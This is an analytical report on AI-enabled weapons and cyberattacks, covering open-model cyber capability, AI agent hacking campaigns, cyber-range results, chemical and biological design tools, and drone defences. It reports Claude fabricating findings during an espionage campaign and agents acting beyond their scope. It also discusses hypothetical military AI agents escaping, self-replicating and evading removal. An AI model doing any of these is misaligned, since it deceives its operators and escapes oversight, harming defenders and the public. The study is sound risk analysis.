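In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compared models on hacking tasks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months.

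CAISI, the US government's counterpart to the institute, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has newer figures, based on GLM-5.2's successor, that show a longer lag in hacking ability.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
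| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

UK AISI warns that its result covers only hacking, and it doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Early evidence suggests that open models had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model was significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed ones. Open models' lag may have grown since the jump, although the October figure comes from a different set of tests.

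Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they can see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis relies on patchy data, and private tests have their own bias because some testers use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly.

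All of these estimates are under a year. The lag gives defenders who have the best closed models some time to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them with an open one. Publishing weights still has benefits. UK AISI points out that users can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, that nobody else can change or withdraw their copy, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

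### Why copies spread differently from drones

A group that wants to make ten times as many attacks has to buy about ten times as many drones, because each one takes more parts and work to build. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but the user pays for the computer time to run it.

A model with a trillion weights needs a server with several data-centre chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or tens of dollars an hour to rent. Less demanding users can run a smaller model on a consumer graphics card, which is cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models of this size matched the performance of the best models within a year.

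UK AISI's tests show how cheap the computer time can be. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. The price of three $400 drones would cover 26 attempts with GLM-5.2 or about 1,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This compares only cost, not danger, because an armed drone is dangerous on its first flight, while neither model completed the attack, even though the simulated networks had no active defenders.

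The need for computers still limits how much harm a group can do with a model. But computers are reusable, so if a government cuts off a group's supply of new chips, the group can keep running its model on the computers it already has. If the government cut off the group's supply of motors instead, the group's drone attacks would probably dwindle as it used up its drones.

Drones are partly software too. A trained target-recognition network is a small file, and anyone who has it can install it on a thousand drones as easily as on one. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to make it harder to copy. If someone published a good recognition network for an FPV drone, it would spread as quickly as an open model, but the supply of drones would still depend on factories.

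### Where export controls leak

The main export controls on drones were designed for larger weapons than the ones now in use. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries founded in 1987, is an informal agreement among 35 states. Its members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. They have more discretion over drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Since 2020, the United States has also used more discretion for large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h.

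The range limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) start at 300 km, so they don't cover FPV drones, which can usually fly a few tens of kilometres at most. The Hornet also falls well short of 300 km if its range is not much more than the 100 miles (160 km) reported for its missions. The Houthis' long-range drones do exceed 300 km, but Iran, which supplies them, is not an MTCR member, and neither is China.

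The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states, covers conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Each member decides for itself which exports to license. The weapons list includes drones modified for military use, but a group that arms a hobby drone does so after buying it. The list of civilian goods covers drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes if they can also stay stable in gusts of 46 km/h. Most FPV drones cannot fly for 30 minutes. DJI's Mavic 3, a Chinese camera drone, can fly for about 45 minutes, but its maker rates it for winds of only 43 km/h.

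Changes to either list require consensus among member states, which include Russia. Both lists exempt software in the public domain, so they do not restrict open-source programs for recognising objects in images.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned the sale of many ordinary electronic components to Russia. Bondar examined data on 705 components from Russian drones that can support AI, such as processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from companies with headquarters in the United States, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of the total. Most of the parts were commercial products that are also used in many civilian devices. The American companies did not necessarily break the rules, because a part can pass through several resellers before it reaches Russia. The sanctions may have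 raised Russia's costs, and the data don't show how many more drones it would have built without them. But the sanctions did not stop Russia from building the V2U, a drone with no equipment for communicating with an operator, which Bondar thinks is probably fully autonomous.

For general-purpose AI, the main controls apply to chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are a better target for controls than drone motors because few companies can make them and a large training run needs thousands. But in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Even the lowest figure is five times the 2,000 chips in the Kimi K2.5 calculation. Chinese companies can also rent computers in other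 countries, and governments can relax the controls. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. The leading open models in these comparisons are Chinese, so the controls have not kept China more than several months behind. The lag might be shorter without them. The Chinese open models in Epoch's data took far less computing to train than GPT-5 did, but so did an open model that OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI was not short of chips, so using less computing is not necessarily a sign of scarce chips.

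Almost no controls apply to the weights of trained models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open models, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. Russian developers can obtain open models without smugglers or resellers, and according to Bondar, they now build government and military applications on Western ones, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's models, as well as on Chinese ones.

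## Destructive software: malware and models that design weapons

Unlike a drone, malware that spreads by itself needs no factory, because it uses its victims' computers to make and run more copies. Two of the best-known examples, Stuxnet and NotPetya, followed rules that programmers had written in advance, and neither used machine learning.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, Iran. News investigations have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran.

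On nearly all of those computers, Stuxnet only searched for others to infect. Its developers wrote it to do damage only where it found a specific configuration of industrial equipment. Symantec, the security company where the three researchers worked, later found that an early version checked extensively that it was in the right place before it activated. The developers also set Stuxnet to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

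It is unclear how well the attack worked. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, but Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a detailed 2013 analysis, points out that there is no information on how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected. Stuxnet showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings so they wouldn't notice the damage. Even a fixed program can deceive people if its developers know in advance what those people will look at.

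The NotPetya malware damaged every computer it could, spreading in June 2017 from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world. According to a case study by Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022), it combined a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency with one a French researcher created in 2011. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid did not get their data back. Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that one large Ukrainian bank lost its network in 45 seconds.

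Britain and the United States blamed Russia the following February. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and noted that Russian computers had been among the victims. Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, since malware that doesn't check its location can easily spread back to its developers' country.

Estimates of the losses vary widely. Companies had reported $1.2 billion by late 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. The White House later put the total at $10 billion. Six of the worst-hit companies, including Merck and Maersk, lost a combined $2.3 billion or so, which means most of the White House's figure has to come from other victims, and that part is hard to verify.

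Both programs spread well beyond their intended targets, but Stuxnet did bystanders much less harm because it checked that it had reached its target before acting. Building that check took a lot of work because Stuxnet's developers had to learn how one secret plant was set up. Attackers who are in a hurry or don't care whom they hurt can leave out such a check.

Self-spreading malware also weakens the earlier bound on wrong strikes, because a worm copies itself as it spreads. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of computers infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before people could organise a response. It then had almost nothing left to infect, because it could exploit only one weakness. For fixed code, the number of vulnerable computers replaces *M*,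 the number of munitions, in the bound.

When malware's code is fixed, every copy can also share the same flaw, and this kind of common-mode failure can help defenders. In May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that WannaCry tried to contact. Registering it turned out to make new copies shut down, and the outbreak soon slowed.

### What adaptation adds to fixed code

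Fixed code stops at an obstacle its developer did not foresee, but an AI agent can read the error message, guess the cause and try something else. It can therefore attack computers that have none of the weaknesses on a prepared list. An agent could also be more selective, since an attacker might tell it to spare hospitals and it might recognise one from the hospital's files. But Stuxnet's developers could test its check for the intended target before release and expect the same result every time, while agents sometimes act outside the scope they were given.

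The best-documented early case of agents attacking many targets was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

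Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could supervise 24 to 30 attacks at once.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This is Anthropic's own account, and it includes no technical data outsiders could use to verify it. The 80–90% figure also depends on how one measures work, because choosing a target may take little time but matters more than anything that follows.

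Langner warned that experts would eventually package attack code into tools that much less skilled people could use, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*. ARTEX, a program that its developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing, comes close to being such a tool. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into tasks for several AI agents, which run on an outside model.

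Since August, various attackers have used ARTEX against organisations around the world. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they first targeted the organisation. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but other people had already copied it, and in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 installations from the internet.

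On 22 October the European Commission detected a cyberattack and took several applications offline in response. In Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), a spokesperson called the attack AI-generated and said it involved a publicly available tool, which he did not name. Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX. The Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole. Some of its digital tools were still offline four weeks later, according to the Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026).

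ARTEX belongs partly to both categories, because a specialised program directs the attack and a general-purpose model supplies the intelligence. The attackers in these cases apparently wanted information or money. There seems to be no public case of AI agents causing destruction on NotPetya's scale.

### How well frontier models can attack a network

AISI has measured this on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. One range involves the 32-step attack on which open models trailed the best closed ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of that attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The table also includes results from December on Zero Energy, a harder network.

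| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 32-step attack | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 32-step attack | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control network | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 32-step attack | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
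| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better, but a small improvement in reliability at each step could explain a large gain in the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an agent that got each step right 96.3% of the time would succeed in 30% of attempts. Raising that to 98.4% would double its success rate to 60%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so this is a rough guide.

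The networks in the April and May tests were small and had no active defenders, and the agent began with access to them. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended company systems, but not necessarily well-defended ones.

Zero Energy was meant to be harder. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the agents only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Adaptation let the agents find a route that nobody could have written fixed code for, because nobody knew about it.

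The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under those conditions is above about 78%.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

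Adaptation is slow and costs money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, whereas NotPetya took 45 seconds at the Ukrainian bank, and each new victim cost the attackers nothing extra. An attacker could combine the two by using an agent to find a new weakness and fixed code to exploit it everywhere, so the agent would have to succeed only once.

### Military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that people who study AI risk have overlooked the most plausible route to catastrophe, which is military AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. They think AI safety researchers concentrate too much on superintelligence, and military ethicists on physical weapons. They compare a physical weapon that escapes control to an industrial accident because it soon runs out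 of fuel and ammunition, a limit that cyber agents don't have.

They go through the stages of a cyberattack and find that AI tools can already handle almost every one separately. The remaining step is to combine the tools into an agent, with a module that plans and directs the whole operation. They expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threats to these give a government leverage over its enemies. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its government. Competition would then push states to deploy agents before fully testing them.

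If one of these agents escaped and copied itself across many networks, defenders would have to find every copy. Dubber and Lazar suggest that it could also split itself among many computers and replace the parts that defenders removed.

They acknowledge that, when they wrote, there was no public evidence of anyone deploying such an agent and a reliable planning module was only a possibility. The results on Zero Energy make the planning module much more plausible, because the Astra models worked out a complete attack from a single objective. But the argument depends on whether an agent could copy itself and survive on other people's computers, which the test did not examine.

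Dubber and Lazar argue that computer networks are easier to interpret than the physical world, since messages between computers follow published formats and carry labels. This is a good reply to the objection that autonomous systems are too fragile to work without people. A drone has to determine whether four blurred pixels show a truck, but software can often identify another computer by querying it.

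An AI agent that spreads by copying itself is harder to move and run than ordinary malware because its model is much larger. NotPetya was a few hundred kilobytes and could run on an ordinary office computer. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, around two million times as much, and needs a server with several data-centre chips. Dubber and Lazar point out that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without timely detection, and that an agent could install full copies only on powerful machines. Their first point is a better answer to the difficulty of moving the file than their second is to the difficulty of running it, because the owners of powerful machines are likely to notice if someone else is using them.

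Splitting the model among weaker computers would avoid this, but Dubber and Lazar admit it would slow the agent down. Suppose the model runs across 20 computers in different places, and each handover takes 50 milliseconds. The model would then need a second to write each token, a small fragment of text. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If the model wrote a tenth of them and only read the rest, the writing alone would take about 85 days.

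Better engineering could reduce that delay. Smaller models are also easier to run and hide, and they have matched earlier leading models within a year. The size objection is therefore strong for today's most capable models, but it will probably weaken.

### Models that design molecules and proteins

Some narrow models produce designs instead of carrying out attacks. Drug-discovery software, for example, proposes new molecules and predicts how useful and how toxic each one would be. Its developers want to cure people, so it is not a purpose-built destructive system, but someone else can change it to search for toxic molecules.

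*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which drug-discovery software designed toxic molecules. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran the experiment after a Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak about the misuse of new technology. The company's software normally penalised predicted toxicity, and the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than those weapons.

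The software did exactly what the new score was meant to reward, so this was not specification gaming. The danger came from the people who set that score. In this case they were trying to warn others, and they had not previously thought much about how someone could misuse their work.

The figure of 40,000 is a count of predicted weapons. The researchers made none of the new molecules and did not examine how anyone could make them. A model that flags many candidates may be wrong about most of them, and only laboratory work can show how many it got wrong. States also had effective chemical weapons long before AI, so a shortage of designs was not the main obstacle.

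Biological AI tools do similar work with proteins and genes. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 (23%) as having high misuse potential. Eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues, who cite this assessment, also report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in a survey had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute to, and don't show that anyone has used one to cause harm.

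Jonas Sandbrink argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023) that chatbots and design tools create different risks. Chatbots might help more people gain abilities that experts already have, while design tools might let experts create pathogens worse than existing ones. The distinction is becoming less clear because an AI agent can operate a design tool for a user who doesn't understand it.

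### Why a design is not yet a weapon

A malware file is both the design and the weapon, and anyone who copies it has made another one. A biological design is only information until someone produces it in a laboratory, and many designs turn out not to work. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), experienced scientists with a well-equipped laboratory, used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

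*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory training. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

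Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). That difference is too small to mean anything, since one more success in the chatbot group would have made the numbers equal. More of the chatbot group succeeded at keeping cells alive (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and its members tended to get further in each task. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

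The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, which may make fewer errors and give better practical advice.

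The participants' experience suggests why knowledge was not enough. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The chatbots also often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise these mistakes.

In other ways the trial was easier than building a weapon. The researchers provided a working laboratory and supplies, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Someone making a weapon would have to find a laboratory and supplies, complete every step without simplification, and combine the steps. They would then have to produce enough of the agent, keep it effective and deliver it, all without attracting attention. Any supplier or skilled helper they approached might report them.

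Even groups with money and scientists have struggled to make biological and chemical weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own production plant, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, as Danzig, Sageman and colleagues describe in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect had hoped. An AI model that could diagnose failed experiments might have helped the sect more than a list of new designs.

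These obstacles are much less useful after a release. A contagious pathogen copies itself, like a computer worm, so a group would not need a factory to spread it widely.

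## Defending against autonomous weapons and against hostile AI agents

A drone has to navigate, see and stay in the air to reach its target, and defenders can interfere with each of these. If a pilot controls the drone, defenders can also jam its radio link or look for the pilot. An autonomous drone doesn't need a link or a pilot, but defenders can still shoot it down. An AI agent that attacks a computer network has no aircraft to shoot down, so defenders have to fix flaws in their software, limit access to their systems and detect intrusions quickly.

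Most of the combat data concern the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that can fly itself hundreds of kilometres to preset coordinates. Russia builds its own versions, called Gerans. Most of these drones don't choose their own targets, but the data are also relevant to autonomous weapons because the chance of hitting a drone depends heavily on how high and fast it flies.

### Finding the drone

Defenders use radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers to look for drones. The receivers can help locate the pilot as well as the drone. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who heads the US military's counter-drone task force, told CTC at West Point in June 2026 that much of the task force's recent work had focused on "removing the archer instead of the arrow". A team had just found a ground control station at a military base and caught the operator. Radio receivers can't detect a drone that transmits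 nothing, but it still reflects radar and makes noise.

A drone can hide from radar by flying below the radar's horizon. When Russia's Geran drones did this, Ukraine set up a dense network of cheap microphones, sent out spotters and put the sightings on a shared digital map, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

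Defenders also have to avoid firing at the wrong object. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a laser in Texas against what officials believed was a threatening drone. *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the object might have been a party balloon. Two weeks later, the US military shot down another suspicious object in Texas with a laser, and it turned out to be a Customs and Border Protection drone.

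### Jamming, false signals and decoys

Ross said attacking the control link works very well against commercial drones but less well against modified ones. It has little effect on a drone that can finish its attack alone, and none on one controlled through an optical fibre. *Mikrohullám az ukrán fronton* (Magyar Hírlap, 2026) reports that NATO held a competition for new defences against fibre-optic drones because jammers may be useless against them.

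Defenders can also jam satellite navigation or spoof it by sending false signals that make a drone miscalculate its position. Neither method stops a drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, as the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia could apparently do. Spoofing can also divert a drone towards people its crew never meant to attack.

Decoys are more useful against autonomous attackers. A pilot who sees a tank sway in the wind can recognize it as inflatable and look for another target, but a classifier may keep labelling it a tank. If half the apparent tanks in an area are inflatable and the software can't distinguish them from real ones, the attacker will waste about half its drones. Smoke, by contrast, blocks an ordinary camera whether a person or a program interprets the images.

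Because an enemy can change how it controls its drones, Ross's task force now tries to "attack the physics of flight". Every drone has a physical body, something that keeps it in the air and a sensor. Defences that target these can keep working when the enemy switches from radio control to fibre-optic cable or autonomy.

### Guns, interceptor drones and missiles

Ukraine used mobile teams with heavy machine guns and searchlights against low-flying Geran drones. The teams drove to a point on the drones' expected path. RUSI reports that this worked at first but required about 50,000 people. Russia then began flying the drones at up to 13,000 feet (about 4,000 m), beyond the guns' range.

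Ukraine next turned to interceptor drones, which are fast, usually piloted, and either ram the attacker or explode beside it. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said they made most Shahed interceptions by October 2025, the Kyiv Independent reported. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), citing figures from *The Economist*, reports that Ukraine destroyed 1,704 Shaheds in January 2026, 70% of them with interceptor drones. The defence analyst Federico Borsari told The Independent that interceptors had become a cornerstone of air defence but were no "silver bullet", because they depend on good sensors, quick command and skilled operators.

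To protect its Shahed drones, Russia added rear-facing cameras to spot interceptors, air-to-air missiles to attack helicopters, and then jammers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026). The jammers give defenders the same reason as attackers to adopt autonomy. The British-Ukrainian Octopus interceptor already uses image recognition to steer itself in the final approach.

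Speed has protected drones more effectively. The propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at up to about 185 km/h, while the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 can reach 500 and 600 km/h, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commander said battery-powered interceptors could not reliably catch drones flying faster than 300 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* points out that air defence missiles are fast enough, since they already shoot down cruise missiles, so the jets mainly defeat the cheaper defences.

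Three news articles report figures from Ukraine's General Staff that show the difference: UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs in first ten days* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Slower drones stopped |
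|---|---|---|
| October | 66% | 89% |
| 1–10 November | 83% (1,406 of 1,695) | 91% (1,662 of 1,824) |
| 22–28 November | 77% (871 of 1,126) | 91% |

Ukraine has an interest in reporting high rates, and the November figures for slower drones include Russian decoys. Decoys are meant to draw fire away from Shaheds, so counting those shot down makes the defense look more successful than it was.

The jet-powered drones are more expensive and harder to build, and Russia has launched fewer drones since it began relying on them. It launched nearly 7,500 in May, when interception rates peaked at around 95%. At that rate, about 375 would have got through. In October, it launched 6,473 and 1,614 got through. Even if 95% is too high for the whole of May, October's attacks, with fewer but faster drones, were probably more dangerous.

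Nearer the front, the General Staff claims to have shot down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones in the week to 4 November, or 91%. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that the military did not say which weapons had stopped them. Even at that rate, about 100 drones a day got through.

Iran attacked neighbouring Gulf states after the United States and Israel began bombing it in early 2026. The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began* reports that the United Arab Emirates claimed to have intercepted 876 of 941 Iranian drones (93%) in the first days. By June the Gulf states together had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to their regional organisation's top official, cited in Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). An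 Emirati defence ministry spokesman attributed most of the country's damage and injuries to falling debris from interceptions, in Fakti.bg's *UAE registers 186 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles fired at country*.

### Lasers, microwaves and nets

A laser heats one spot on a drone until something fails, and usually attacks one drone at a time. A high-power microwave weapon disrupts electronics with a wider beam, so it can stop several drones at once. Centrum.cz's *49 dronů, jediný pulz. Pentagon vybral mikrovlnnou zbraň* (2026) explains that the weapon's operators also have to avoid disrupting other equipment in the beam. Jamming blocks signals to a drone, but microwaves can damage the drone itself, so they can work even on a drone that receives no signals.

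Demonstrations have gone well:

- In April 2025, the British government announced that a radio-wave weapon had stopped several drones at once, according to Ruitenberg (2025), in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*. The tests involved more than 100 drones in total, in groups of up to eight.
- In August 2025, Leonidas, a microwave weapon from the American company Epirus, disabled 49 drones in Indiana.
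- In December 2025, Leonidas disabled a fibre-optic drone, according to Epirus.
- In June 2026, a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a group in New Mexico.

In each of these demonstrations, the organisers chose the drones and the conditions. An enemy could add shielding, attack from several directions or fly something else at the weapon first. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for a year-long trial at American bases, where soldiers will operate and maintain them. The trial should reveal more about reliability than another demonstration would, but it may not include a determined attacker.

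Nets, the simplest defence, catch a drone's propellers or make it explode before it reaches its target. Autonomy helps a drone little against them, because with the 640-pixel camera from the earlier example, a cord 2 mm thick is narrower than a pixel until the drone is about a metre away. A pilot watching the same images would not see the cord in time either. But nets protect only what is under them, and a large enough explosion can tear one open for the next drone.

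### Saturation

Every defence that shoots at drones can engage only so many at a time. Attackers exploit this through saturation, which means sending more weapons at once than the defence can engage. If *N* drones attack, the defenders can engage *K* of them with one shot each, and each shot has a probability *p* of success, the average number that get through is:

*N* − *p* × min(*N*, *K*)

Suppose 100 drones attack, the defenders can shoot at only 60, and 80% of shots succeed. The defenders stop 48 drones and 52 get through, including 40 that were never shot at. Perfect accuracy would still let those 40 through. If the defenders could instead shoot at all 100 with the same 80% accuracy, only 20 would get through. If the attacker sends another 100 drones, all of the additional drones get through.

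Autonomy makes saturation easier because one crew can launch many drones without a pilot for each. Faster drones also make it easier because they give defenders less time to respond. Suppose a laser has a range of 3 km and needs five seconds for each drone, including the time to aim at the next one. Drones flying at 185 km/h spend 58 seconds within range, enough time for the laser to stop 11. At 500 km/h they spend only 22 seconds there, and the laser can stop four.

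Russia first damaged a Patriot system in Ukraine this way. RUSI reports that 75 Geran drones attacked it one after another and that the defenders shot down 73 of them (97%).

The interception rate can also rise without reducing the number of drones that get through. In May 2026 the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the rate at which interceptor drones stopped Shaheds had doubled in four months, but that Russia's monthly launches were growing by 35%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026). If launches rise from 100 to 135 while the overall interception rate rises from 80% to 85%, about 20 drones still get through.

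### What the shots cost

*Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks* (News, 2026) gives prices of $20,000–50,000 for a Shahed and $3–5 million for a PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot's most advanced missile. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs about $2,000–2,500. At these prices, the 60 shots in the example would cost $180–300 million with PAC-3 MSEs and about $120,000–150,000 with Stings.

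| Weapon | Cost of 60 shots | Compared with the price of 100 Shaheds ($2–5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | $180–300 million | 36 to 150 times as much |
| Sting | $120,000–150,000 | 2.4% to 7.5% as much |

The comparison assumes that both weapons are equally accurate, which is unlikely, but defenders can make up for poor accuracy by launching more of the cheap interceptors. If each Sting had a 40% chance of success and defenders sent five at every drone, about 8 of the 100 drones would get through (100 × 0.6⁵). The 500 Stings would cost about $1.15 million, still less than the attack cost.

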